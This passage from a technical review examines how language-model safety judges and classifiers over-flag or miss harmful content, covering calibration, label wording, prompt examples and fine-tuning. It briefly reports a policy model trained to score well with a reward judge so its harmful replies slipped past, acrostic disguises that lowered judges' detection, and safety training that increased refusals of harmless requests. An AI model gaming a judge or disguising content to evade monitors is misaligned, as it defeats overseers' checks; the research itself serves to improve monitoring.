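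Mistral Medium 3 put 417 of the 465 harmless conversations (90%) in a harmful category, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning on did so for 3%. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.4, 25% for GPT-4o, 23% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reasoning had no consistent effect. It cut the rate from 69% to 12% for Qwen3-30B, but raised it slightly for DeepSeek V4 Pro (6% to 8%) and V4 Flash (15% to 18%).

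Ren and colleagues report no miss rates, but we can partly infer them from their other figures. Mistral Medium 3 labelled only 48 conversations harmless, all correctly, so it missed no unsafe ones. Qwen3-4B had an overall accuracy of 53% and did well on harmless conversations, so it must have put only about 41% of the unsafe ones in the right category. It probably labelled many of the rest harmless, which would explain why it raised so few false alarms.

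For 16 of the 20 models, more than 20% of the conversations the model labelled harmless were unsafe. These errors are misses, though Ren and colleagues read them as more evidence of over-flagging. Most of these models were therefore both missing unsafe conversations and over-flagging harmless ones.

The false-alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary conversations. The researchers built the set by running six Llama and Qwen models over a much larger collection and keeping only the conversations that at least four of them flagged. The harmless conversations that remained were therefore the confusing ones, such as role-play about a violent abduction.

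The published false-alarm rates for those six models imply that an average of 2.7 of them flagged each harmless conversation, but the selection rule required at least four to do so. The screening and the benchmark must have counted flags differently. The annotator also chose the final labels after seeing how most of the 20 models had answered, which probably makes the models look more accurate than they are.

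*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Brown and colleagues, 2026) looked for grooming, harassment and other harm that the gaming platform's filter had left visible. Two annotators labelled 1,967 blocks of 50 chat messages and found 287 unsafe (14.6%). The zero-shot results for four models follow.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision | Prediction bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
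| Phi-4 | 79.4% | 40% | 32% | +25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.5% | 73% | 26% | +182% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 46% | 20% | +128% |
| Llama 4 | 41.2% | 82% | 17% | +372% |

A program that always answered "safe" would have been right 85.4% of the time, more often than any of the four models. Phi-4, the most accurate of them, found only 40% of the unsafe chats, even though it flagged 25% more chats than were unsafe. Most of the chats it flagged were safe.

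The scoring rule explains some of the over-flagging. The models chose from four labels, and the researchers counted every label except "Absolutely safe" as a flag, even "Possibly safe". Under that rule, gpt-oss-120b with examples in its prompt had a precision of 32%. When the researchers ran it on their full collection, they reviewed only chats it labelled "Absolutely unsafe", and 322 of the 440 they checked (73%) were unsafe. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers sampled the 440 by category and game rather than at random, but the gap is large.

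### Over-prediction outside safety

A language-model judge can also find too many positive cases on tasks unrelated to safety. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, gave models a passage from a French court decision and an article of the Civil Code, and asked whether the court had applied the article without naming it. Legal experts labelled 450 of the 1,015 pairs (44%) as positive, meaning that the passage did apply the article.

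Nine of the ten zero-shot models answered "yes" more often than that. Their rates ranged from 54% for Qwen2.5-7B to 96% for Command-R 35B, with Gemma 2 27B at 94% and Qwen3-32B at 85%. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception at 22%, while the larger Llama 3.1 70B answered "yes" 84% of the time.

The pairs were unusually hard because the researchers had kept only those to which OpenAI's o3 had answered "yes", so a strong model had already misclassified every negative case. One expert accepted 50% of the pairs and another accepted 67%, and a third settled their disagreements.

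SaulLM-7B, a model trained on legal text, had learned more about the pairs than its answers showed. It answered "yes" to 95% of them, and its answers barely correlated with the experts' labels (0.03). A simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations of the same pairs reached a correlation of 0.47, the best result for any single model in that test.

In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), models including gpt-oss-120b also flagged too many transactions as money laundering, after seeing a few labelled examples. False alarms made up 39% to 64% of all cases, depending on the model, and misses never exceeded 5%.

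### Newer models

Most of these studies test each judge on a single dataset, so it is hard to tell whether a result reflects the judge or the task. Wang and Gao (2026), in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, ran five judges on four sets of records of what AI agents had done. The judges scored each record from 1 to 5 for risk, and a score of 3 or more counted as a flag. The researchers had revised the original labels in two of the four sets.

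Prediction bias equals sensitivity divided by precision, minus one, so it can be calculated from the published results. The table lists each judge's prediction bias, with the share of unsafe records in brackets.

| | R-Judge (53%) | ATBench500 (50%) | TraceSafe (50%) | MCPHunt (22%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | −11% | −20% | −35% | −61% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −20% | −66% | −77% | −82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −11% | −13% | −89% | −86% |
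| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +57% | +72% | +15% | +44% |
| JEV | −9% | +12% | −12% | +26% |

GLM-5.2, Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged too few records in every set, and DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged too many in every set. JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, flagged too many in some sets and too few in others. How much a judge over- or under-flagged depended heavily on the task. GLM-5.2's shortfall was much larger on TraceSafe than on ATBench500, although half of the records in each set were unsafe.

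DeepSeek V4 Pro's figures leave out the many records for which it returned no valid verdict. Like Fanar, it failed to return one more often on unsafe records than on safe ones. On MCPHunt, its published rates imply that it gave a verdict on about 180 of the 797 unsafe records (23%) and on 78% of the safe ones. Its accuracy of 92.9% was the highest of the five judges, but it correctly flagged only about 19 unsafe records.

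*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examines JEV's most confident verdicts. On one set of human-labelled replies, JEV confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, missed about half of those 30.

Much newer general models did little better on replies of this kind. Lee and colleagues collected ten harmful replies that JEV had confidently passed, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one. With so few replies, the true catch rate could be as high as 45%. The replies came from a model that the researchers had trained to score well with JEV, so they were likely to look harmless. Among replies JEV was unsure about, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of the 9 harmful ones but also flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones.

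### What the direction of error depends on

Judges given the same items and instructions differ greatly. This is the best-supported pattern, appearing in the human-rights, companion, Roblox, legal and agent studies. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicts whether it will miss problems or flag too many, as the two Llama 3.1 models and the two DeepSeek V4 models show. In a much smaller test, Reynolds had three models judge the same outputs. Mistral Small recognised six of the seven outputs that broke the rules, and GLM-4.7 Flash recognised three.

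It is less clear whether a judge that misses problems on one task, or flags too many, will do the same on another. Wang and Gao's results suggest that many do, but all four of their datasets concern agents. GPT-4o flagged only 8% of the unethical counselling replies in Kong and Moon's data under a bare prompt, but it apparently over-flagged Replika conversations, flagging a quarter of the harmless ones.

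A tendency to choose the agreeable label might explain the errors on both feedback and court decisions. Models judging feedback answered "valid" too often and missed problems, while models judging court decisions answered "yes" too often and raised false alarms. This tendency would not explain why so many models labelled harmless Replika conversations harmful. None of these studies tested the effect of label wording by swapping the labels on the same items.

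Judges also seem to react to how harmful a text looks. Many of the misaligned answers in *UDHRBench* calmly appealed to efficiency or public safety, while the harmless Replika role-play was full of screaming. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence from Chinese test items. It disguised risky requests in 21 ways and ran seven automated judges on the replies. Hiding the content in an acrostic, where the first characters of the lines spell out a message, lowered the sensitivity of all seven.

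A narrow definition of harm can make the task much easier. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a zero-shot judge was asked to flag only replies that gave concrete, usable help with a harmful request. It missed 3 of 366 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 6 of 258 safe ones. These figures come from one dataset and one researcher's labels, but they show that a zero-shot judge can make few errors of either kind.

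Prevalence does not predict the direction of error in these studies. Judges flagged too much when 15% of chats were unsafe and too little when half of the agent records were. But prevalence does affect which error is more numerous. If *π* is the prevalence, misses outnumber false alarms only when

*π* / (1 − *π*) > false-alarm rate / (1 − sensitivity).

If 1.2% of answers were misaligned, Fanar would miss as many misaligned answers as it wrongly flagged. At 1%, with the same error rates, it would flag 13% more answers than were misaligned and still miss three-quarters of the misaligned ones. For GLM-5.2 on MCPHunt, misses and wrong flags would be equally common at a prevalence of about 3%.

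A judge that flags too few items in a test set rich in problems can flag too many in live traffic, where problems are rarer, even if its behaviour doesn't change. Prediction bias on such a test set is therefore a poor guide to how many items the judge will flag in use. Sensitivity, the share of problems the judge catches, carries over better if the real problems resemble those in the test set.

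## Why an untrained judge leans towards "no problem"

A zero-shot judge's input doesn't show how common a problem is, so any lean towards "no problem" must have another source. Researchers have traced it to the label words, the model's training and the prompt. They can easily test label words and prompts by changing them and rerunning the same model on the same items. The effect of training is harder to test because this usually requires comparing models that differ in many other ways. Any of these causes can also make a judge flag too many items.

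### How a label wins by default

When a judge has to answer "safe" or "unsafe", the model computes a probability for each word, and the likelier word becomes the verdict. Suppose that with the conversation left blank, a judge gives "safe" 75% and "unsafe" 25%. These are its label priors, and they favour "safe" by three to one. The judge then reads a conversation whose content favours "unsafe" by two to one. The prior and the evidence multiply:

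odds of "unsafe" = prior odds × evidence = (25 / 75) × 2 = 2/3

Odds of 2/3 mean a 40% probability of "unsafe" and 60% of "safe", so the judge answers "safe" even though the content is evidence for "unsafe".

This judge flags a conversation only if the evidence favors "unsafe" by more than three to one. Detailed instructions for building a bomb would easily exceed that threshold, so the prior matters mainly for doubtful items. If the priors were reversed, the judge would flag those items and raise more false alarms.

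### Removing the prior

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The developer first runs the judge on a placeholder such as "N/A" to estimate each label's prior. For each real item, the developer divides each label's probability by its prior and rescales the results to sum to one. In the example, "unsafe" becomes 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6 and "safe" becomes 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. Rescaling gives 67% for "unsafe" and 33% for "safe", which recovers the two-to-one evidence and changes the verdict to "unsafe".

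With two labels, this is the same as flagging every item whose original probability of "unsafe" is above 25%. Contextual calibration therefore sets a threshold without labelled data. It doesn't change how the items are ranked, so it can't help a judge that is poor at telling unsafe items from safe ones.

The method assumes that text without content should be equally likely to get either label. That is reasonable for film reviews, where "N/A" is neither positive nor negative. But an empty message is safe, so a judge that labels it "safe" may be right. Dividing the judge's label probabilities by the ones it gives an empty message would then make it flag too many messages.

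The estimate also depends on the placeholder. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, tested GPT-J, an open model from 2021, on classifying tweets as "neutral" or "hate". Given random English words, it favoured neither label. Given random words from the tweets themselves, it gave "hate" a probability of 95%. It also labelled most of the real tweets hateful, although only about half were.

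Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias, because the usual vocabulary of a subject makes the model favour one label. Their remedy, domain-context calibration, estimates the priors from 20 strings, each made of words picked at random from the items to be judged. They scored models by the mean of the F1 scores for each label, where 100 is perfect. Without labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-J averaged 56.0 on three sets of tweets. Domain-context calibration raised this to 65.9, but contextual calibration lowered it to 30.9. GPT-3 showed the same pattern.

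Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, ran a broader test with ten models and 279 tasks. They measured how much a model's accuracy varied between labels by dividing the standard deviation of its per-label accuracies by its overall accuracy. A model that was right on 96% of one label and 24% of the other, with equal numbers of each, would score 0.6. With two examples or none in the prompt, the Llama 2 models all scored about 0.6 or higher. Contextual calibration brought little or no gain and made the bias substantially worse in models trained to follow instructions. Domain-context calibration often helped, mainly when the prompt contained few examples.

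These models are now old, but the more recent *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) also found contextual calibration unreliable. It tested five models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, three of which are diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In 45 cases, a model gave nearly every item the same label. Contextual calibration fixed 16 of them. Batch calibration, which subtracts the average score of the whole batch, restored an even balance of labels in all 45 and good accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the scores contained no usable information about the items, so no threshold could have helped.

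Batch calibration worked well partly because each test had equal numbers of items with each label. When 1% of the conversations in a batch contain a problem, the average score is close to that of a typical harmless conversation, so a threshold set at the average could flag about half of the batch.

### The words used as labels

Guo and Yuan also varied the label words. They had the models classify statements from XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests, using the labels "safe" and "unsafe" in one test and "clean" and "toxic" in another. The prompt contained eight labelled examples, four of each kind. An unbiased model would have used each label about half the time.

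| | Answered "safe" | Answered "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA Base | 35% | 100% |
| LLaDA Instruct | 30% | 100% |
| iLLaDA | 0% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0% | 46% |

All five models chose the problem label more often when it was "unsafe" than when it was "toxic". The two LLaDA models flagged too much with "unsafe" and nothing with "toxic". Some of the difference may be legitimate, because a question about committing a crime can be unsafe without being toxic.

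Another test avoids this difficulty by using labels unrelated to the task. Guo and Yuan took labelled film reviews and replaced "positive" and "negative" with pairs such as "strong" and "weak" or "fast" and "slow". All five models used "strong" and "weak" about equally often, but with "fast" and "slow", LLaDA Base labelled every review "fast". Only the label words had changed, so they must have caused the bias.

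It is hard to predict which word a model will favour. Zhao and colleagues linked the preference to how often a label appears in training text, but in Guo and Yuan's tests, models favoured the more common word in only 7 of the 14 cases where the two words clearly differed in frequency. Results from prompts that include examples also don't carry over reliably to zero-shot judges. Without examples, iLLaDA leaned slightly towards "safe" (61%), but adding balanced examples made it answer "unsafe" every time.

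A label's length can matter too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, studied labels that consist of several tokens. The usual score for such a label is the product of its token probabilities:

P(label) = P(*t*₁) × P(*t*₂ | *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

Each extra token multiplies a label's score by a number below one, so longer labels tend to score lower. If a model splits "unsafe" into "un" and "safe", with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, the label scores 0.36, which is lower than a single-token "safe" at 0.5.

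Taking the *n*th root of the product removes the penalty for length but creates another bias. The score for "unsafe" becomes √0.36 = 0.6, which is now higher than the score for "safe", largely because "safe" was predictable after "un". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore take the root and then divide it by the label's score on content-free text, calculated the same way. Averaged over eight datasets, this beat the next-best method by 6.9 to 8.8 points of F1, depending on the model.

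Most of the gain came from tasks with many long labels, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. On the two datasets with only four or five simple labels, the correction usually did worse than the raw probabilities. Guo and Yuan tried it on 15 two-label cases where a model gave nearly every item the same label, and it fixed none of them. Label length is therefore unlikely to explain much of the lean in a two-label safety judge. Label length also matters less when a judge writes out its verdict, since the first token usually determines the rest.

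### "Yes" and "no"

Many safety prompts ask a yes/no question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models tend to agree with such questions, as people do in surveys. Five models answered questions about legal texts in several forms. One form offered two options, such as "valid" and "void", another asked whether the clause was valid, and a third asked whether the model disagreed that it was valid.

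In English, changing the two-option question to a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "void" by 31% to 203%. The table gives the share of answers under each wording that rejected the claim that the clause was valid.

| | Chose the second option | "No" to "Is it valid?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 78% |
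| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 57% |

The last column doesn't support Braun's conclusion that the models favour the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" means that the clause is valid, so the share of "no" answers should be compared with the share of "valid" answers to the two-option question. All five models answered "no" less often than they answered "valid". Braun compared "no" with "void" instead, which made "no" appear to rise in four of the five.

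The models rejected the statement more often in both reworded forms, by answering "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They may tend to reject whatever statement the question contains. Or they may have favoured "valid" in the two-option question because it was always listed first, an advantage the other wordings removed. Braun didn't swap the order of the options, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

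It's also unclear how many of the extra rejections were correct. Braun reports changes in correct and incorrect "no" answers separately, but for three of the five models both changes are smaller than the overall rise, which is impossible if all three figures come from the same set of answers.

The other languages showed no clear pattern. With the yes/no question, the change in "no"-equivalent answers ranged from −24% to +220% in German and from −29% to +536% in Polish, depending on the model. Braun used only one task in each of those languages.

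Other studies have found a lean towards "yes", which a general preference for "no" can't explain. With eight examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B answered "yes" to everything in Guo and Yuan's yes/no test. Nine of the ten models that judged French court decisions also answered "yes" too often.

A developer can test whether the question's wording is biasing a judge by asking both "Is this reply harmful?" and "Is this reply safe?" about the same items. A judge that favours the word "no", or tends to reject whatever the question proposes, will miss problems under the first question and raise false alarms under the second. If it misses the same problems under both, the wording is probably not the cause.

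### What training contributes

Zhang and colleagues give the best-known account of how training makes a model lean towards one answer. They compared two models trained mainly on collections of tasks written as instructions (Flan-T5 and OPT-IML) with two also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat). In that method, people rate a model's replies, and training rewards the kind they prefer. The table gives each model's prediction bias for abusive text. The percentages in the headings are the shares of abusive texts, calculated from the published biases.

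| | Civil Comments (8%) | HASOC (25%) | OLID (28%) | HatEval (43%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | −32% | −24% | −38% | 0% | −24% |
| OPT-IML | +112% | −60% | −47% | −52% | −12% |
| GPT-3.5 | +86% | +7% | +5% | −16% | +21% |
| Llama 2-Chat | +508% | +2% | +29% | +15% | +139% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute under-flagging to training data that is mostly harmless text. They also suggest that Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5 over-flag because safety training taught them to treat anything suspicious as abusive.

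The averages fit this account better than the individual results do. Zhang and colleagues found that each model consistently flagged either too many or too few texts across the datasets, with two exceptions. OPT-IML, which usually flagged too few, flagged more than twice as many texts as were abusive in Civil Comments, and GPT-3.5, which usually flagged too many, flagged too few in HatEval. Llama 2-Chat's average of +139% comes almost entirely from Civil Comments, where it flagged nearly half of all comments although only 8% were abusive. Its average on the other three datasets was +16%.

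A test with three labels fits even less well. On a set of tweets labelled "normal", "offensive" or "hate speech", all four models overused "hate speech", the rarest label. Flan-T5 over-predicted it by 61%, about as much as Llama 2-Chat did.

The four models also differ in size, architecture and developer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. A better test would train copies of one base model on the same instructions, changing only the share of harmful examples or the amount of safety training. Llama 2's developers did something similar when they varied the amount of safety data. As Zhang and colleagues note, more safety data made the model refuse more harmless requests. This supports their account of over-flagging only indirectly, because it concerns refusals rather than classification.

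Guo and Yuan provide a closer comparison for ordinary chat training, because LLaDA Instruct is LLaDA Base with further training on conversations. That training barely changed how often the model answered "safe" (35% before and 30% after), and both versions always answered "clean" instead of "toxic". But it raised how often the model answered "true" instead of "false" from 41% to 96%. Chat training can evidently create a strong lean with one pair of labels and have almost no effect on others. The comparison doesn't show what safety training would do.

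### Offensive words

A model may also learn to associate particular words with harm. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, tested eleven models on comments that people had labelled benign. Every model wrongly flagged comments containing offensive words more often than those without them. The larger models in each family wrongly flagged fewer comments both with and without offensive words.

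Offensive words explain only some of GPT-4o's false alarms. Roughly half were on comments without offensive words, mainly because such comments were so common. In one of the three datasets, benign comments without offensive words outnumbered those with them by 3.6 to 1. If false alarms in that dataset were split evenly between the two groups, a benign comment with offensive words would be 3.6 times as likely to be flagged as one without. GPT-4o-mini decided which comments contained offensive words, so some may be in the wrong group.

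The comments without offensive words were often short and ambiguous, such as "Can you read?" Wang and colleagues asked the models to describe a likely speaker and situation for these comments, to see what the models associated with them. The descriptions involved arguments, conspiracy theories and politics more often for comments a model had wrongly flagged than for those it had correctly passed. Wang and colleagues then added a topic cue to the start of comments, and the false-alarm rate changed. This is better evidence than the descriptions because it shows that the topic itself affected the verdict.

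These findings fit GPT-J's 95% prior for "hate" when given random words from tweets. They also suggest why a judge can both over-flag and miss problems in the same test. If alarming words push a judge towards "harmful", calm words probably push it the other way. Wang and colleagues tested only benign comments, so their study provides no direct evidence about misses.

### Instructions for doubtful cases

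A prompt can explicitly set a default label for doubtful cases. *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu et al., 2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to label Bengali social-media comments. The prompt's defaults were "Other" for an unclear topic, "Neutral" for an unclear sentiment, and "No" when it was unclear whether a comment was hateful or sarcastic. The prompt also asked the models to prefer neutral labels "where appropriate". It included labelled examples, so the test was not strictly zero-shot.

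People labelled 500 of the comments under the same rules and marked 46 as hateful. On average, the models missed 79.9% of these and 75% of the 35 sarcastic comments. The table shows how many of the 500 comments received each default label and how many received the label "hateful".

| | "Other" topic | "Neutral" sentiment | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 291 | 316 | 46 |
| Claude | 169 | 173 | 26 |
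| ChatGPT | 427 | 446 | 9 |
| Gemini | 390 | 460 | 11 |
| Grok | 441 | 470 | 10 |

Pramanik and colleagues blame the instructions rather than the individual models, but they report no run without the default rule, so there is no direct evidence of how much it mattered. The human annotators followed the same rule and still found 46 hateful comments. Claude had the same instructions too, yet it used "Other" and "Neutral" much less often than the annotators did. The rule may have affected the other three models more, but it can't be the whole explanation.

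Another possible cause is that the models received a file of comments and had to return it labelled, whereas most judges receive one item at a time. A model that sees many comments together can infer that most are harmless, and it may give each one less attention than it would if it saw that comment alone. The models may also be worse at recognising hate in Bengali.

The average figures suggest that the models used a strict threshold and separated hateful from harmless comments imperfectly. On average, they labelled 14 comments hateful, about 9 of them correctly, so they wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless comments. With 20% sensitivity, that gives a *d*′ (separation) of 1.5 and a *c* (strictness of the threshold) of 1.6. By the signal detection formula, loosening the threshold until the models flagged 10% of harmless comments would raise sensitivity to about 57%.

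A simple experiment could isolate the rule's effect by having the same models label the same comments three times, once told to answer "No" when unsure, once told to answer "Yes" when unsure, and once given no rule. There is some reason to expect a difference, because prompts that stressed refusal made all 13 models in Gupta and Tanwisuth's work refuse more readily. Instructions that explain the problem may help more. For example, a prompt about ethical counselling raised GPT-4o's sensitivity without adding false alarms.

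### Labelled examples in the prompt

Examples in a judge's prompt can also make it lean towards "no problem", although the judge is then no longer zero-shot. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. A wrong answer is the positive case, so rejecting an answer counts as flagging a problem.

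Two people labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. The table gives the results for the first dataset, NExT-QA.

| Examples in the prompt | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 rejections, 1 acceptance | 62% | 27% |
| 2 of each (first set) | 54% | 37% |
| 2 of each (second set) | 62% | 32% |
| 1 rejection, 3 acceptances | 24% | 6% |

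When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of the answers, compared with 56.5% for the human labellers. On the second dataset, the gap was 19.5 percentage points. When most of the examples were rejections, the judge's acceptance rate was within 1.5 points of the labellers' on both datasets.

When the judge was shown mostly examples of accepted answers, it missed three-quarters of the wrong answers, but it was no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its *d*′ works out to 0.8, within the range of 0.4 to 0.9 for the other sets of examples. The examples mainly changed how much evidence the judge needed to reject an answer.

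Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already favoured acceptance, so examples of accepted answers strengthened this lean while examples of rejected answers only cancelled it. The results with balanced examples don't show such a lean. On NExT-QA, the judge given balanced examples accepted slightly fewer answers than the human labellers did. The researchers didn't record the token probabilities, which would have shown how the examples affected the label prior.

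The experiment also used only one set of examples skewed in each direction, and the accepting set contained a different mix of question types. The chance selection of examples can change results substantially. With a single example in the prompt, the judge's acceptance rate on NExT-QA varied by 18 points across five draws. The one-sided effect therefore needs to be replicated with more sets and other judges.

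When problems are rare, examples picked at random are especially likely to be labelled "no problem". If 1% of conversations contain a problem and a developer picks four at random as examples, there is a 96% chance that all four will be harmless. Choosing equal numbers of each label avoids this, but it doesn't guarantee a balanced judge. Guo and Yuan gave LLaDA Base equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. It answered "safe" 35% of the time when the labels alternated and 2% of the time when all the safe examples came before the unsafe ones.

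*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether examples improve judges of mental-health advice. The judges looked for invented facts and missing information, such as a crisis helpline. On a sample in which half of the replies had an omission, two examples raised GPT-5's F1 score from 0.678 to 0.700. Both results are poor, since a judge that flagged every reply in such a sample would score 0.667. The F1 scores don't show whether the examples reduced misses or false alarms.

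Examples did little to improve the detection of invented facts. On a second dataset, GPT-5 reached an F1 of only 0.516 with eight examples. Rewriting the prompt wasn't much more effective, as an automatic search through 50 rounds of prompt changes raised sensitivity to invented facts from 28% to 33%.

Judges given no examples erred in different directions depending on the type of problem. In balanced samples, GPT-4o-mini found only 9.3% of the replies with invented facts and raised no false alarms. It found 66.7% of the omissions but also flagged about 57% of the complete replies. o3 found more than 85% of the omissions, but about four in five of its flags were wrong.

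A lower threshold couldn't have fixed GPT-4o-mini's poor detection of invented facts. The model scored each reply for severity from 1 to 10, and Hussain and colleagues had already set the cut-off at 2, which gave the best F1. About nine in ten of the replies with invented facts must have scored at or near the bottom of the scale, along with the sound replies. Either the model didn't detect the invented facts, or its scores didn't reflect what it detected.

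### Stating how common the problem is

If a zero-shot judge lacks information about prevalence, a developer can put that information in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried including either the percentage of texts with each label or only which labels were more common. They took these frequencies from each dataset's training data.

The percentages reduced Llama 2-Chat's average over-prediction from +139% to +82%. The verbal version reduced it to −9%, but this figure averages out large errors in opposite directions. The model still flagged 94% more texts than it should have on Civil Comments, and an average of 44% fewer on the other three datasets. On OLID, one of those three, its prediction bias went from +29% to −55%, and its F1 score for abusive text fell from 63% to 48%.

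The model apparently responded to the stated rate by flagging less in general, without adjusting to the specific figure. Zhang and colleagues also report competitive results from describing the labels as equally common when they were not. If a false frequency works about as well as a true one, the benefit probably doesn't come from the model combining prevalence with the evidence in each text.

Stating the label frequencies didn't help Flan-T5 or OPT-IML, which already flagged too little on average. On HateXplain, a dataset with three labels, GPT-3.5 used "normal" 69% less often than it should have, and stating the frequencies increased that shortfall to 84%.

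## How fine-tuning on imbalanced labels changes the decision

Fine-tuning teaches a judge what the annotators counted as the problem, which helps it separate positive cases from the rest. It also teaches the judge how common the problem is in the training data, which changes how readily it flags anything. If problems are rare in that data, this learned frequency alone can cause majority-class bias, even when the judge's probabilities are accurate.

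### One training step

Suppose that a model in training reads a harmful reply and gives it a 10% probability of being harmful. The model computes this probability, *p*, from a score *z* that can be any number:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The score is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and −2.2 gives 10%.

The training program then computes the cross-entropy loss. For a harmful reply the loss is −ln *p*, which is 2.30 when *p* is 10%. For a harmless reply it is −ln(1 − *p*), which is 0.11 at the same *p*. As *z* rises, the loss changes at a rate of *p* − *y*, where *y* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. The rate for the harmful reply is −0.90, so the program adjusts the weights to raise *z*. For a harmless reply the rate would be 0.10, so the program would lower *z*, but by much less.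 All items share the same weights, so each adjustment also changes the scores of similar replies.

These pushes move the model's scores toward the base rate. If 36 of 1,000 replies are harmful and the model can't yet tell them apart from the rest, it might give every reply a score of 10%. The harmful replies then push the score up with a total force of 36 × 0.90, or about 32, while the harmless ones push it down with a force of 964 × 0.10, or about 96. The score falls until the forces balance at the base rate, *p* = 3.6%. After that, the model can reduce the loss only by finding features that distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones.

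### Writing the label or adding a layer

A developer can train the model to write the label as text, such as "safe" or "unsafe". The model keeps its usual output layer, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training makes the correct label more likely. Training starts from the model's existing associations with those words, including any bias towards one of them.

The alternative is to attach a small new layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into one score per label. The layer starts with random weights, so the wording of the labels doesn't bias its scores, and it must learn what each label means from the training items.

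Models that write the label as text and models with a classification layer both learn the base rate when trained with ordinary cross-entropy. With two labels, a model that writes the more likely label is in effect using a threshold of 0.5. A classification layer makes the scores easier to see and the threshold easier to change.

Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, trained both kinds of classifier, those that write the label and those with a new layer, on tweets from a German right-wing extremist network. In one task, 9.1% of the tweets called on readers to do something, such as join a demonstration. Across five language models, the average F1 of the two labels was between 85.2 and 86.8 for classifiers that wrote the label and between 85.8 and 86.6 for those with a new layer.

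This comparison is confounded because the models with a new layer also used class weights and focal loss, two methods for handling imbalance, while the others used plain cross-entropy. Either these differences mattered little or their effects cancelled out.

The new layer was sometimes unstable. In a task with four labels for attitudes to the democratic order, Steigerwald and colleagues trained their largest model five times on different parts of the data. Four runs scored between 59 and 71, and one scored 24. A model that always chose the most common label, which covered 87% of the tweets, would have scored about 23, so the model in the low-scoring run probably chose that label almost always, despite the measures against imbalance.

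### Learning the definition as well as the frequency

A fine-tuned model learns from its labels what the annotators counted as harmful. Mishra and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to label their full set of replies. In the audit sample, it marked 163 pairs as harmful, almost the same number as the looser of the two human annotators. Their classifiers therefore learned a definition closer to the looser one. Training on the stricter annotator's labels would have given the classifiers both a narrower definition of harm and a lower base rate, so the two effects are hard to separate in practice.

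Zhao, Yang and Chen (2025), in *Debiasing the Fine-Grained Classification Task in LLMs with Bias-Aware PEFT*, tried to separate them by adding two terms to the usual loss. A balance term penalises a model for scoring some labels higher on average than others. A separation term rewards it for scoring a label higher on items that carry the label than on items that don't. The table gives F1 scores for a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on two emotion-labelling tasks.

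| Loss used in training | TweetEmotion | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss only | 67.6 | 49.9 |
| With the balance term | 68.3 | 37.8 |
| With the separation term | 73.6 | 54.6 |
| With both | 75.9 | 56.2 |

The separation term improved results on both tasks, while the balance term by itself had little effect on one and made results substantially worse on the other. This suggests that evening out how often a model uses each label is a poor substitute for teaching it to tell the labels apart. However, these tasks have many labels, and the balance term pushes the labels' scores together regardless of how common each emotion is.

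Ordinary fine-tuning can also fail to teach either thing. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned five models on a heavily imbalanced set of hateful tweets, both in full and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The models scored from 3 to 63 before training, but all ten fine-tuned versions scored between 13 and 16. Such similar scores suggest that the fine-tuned models gave nearly every tweet the same label.

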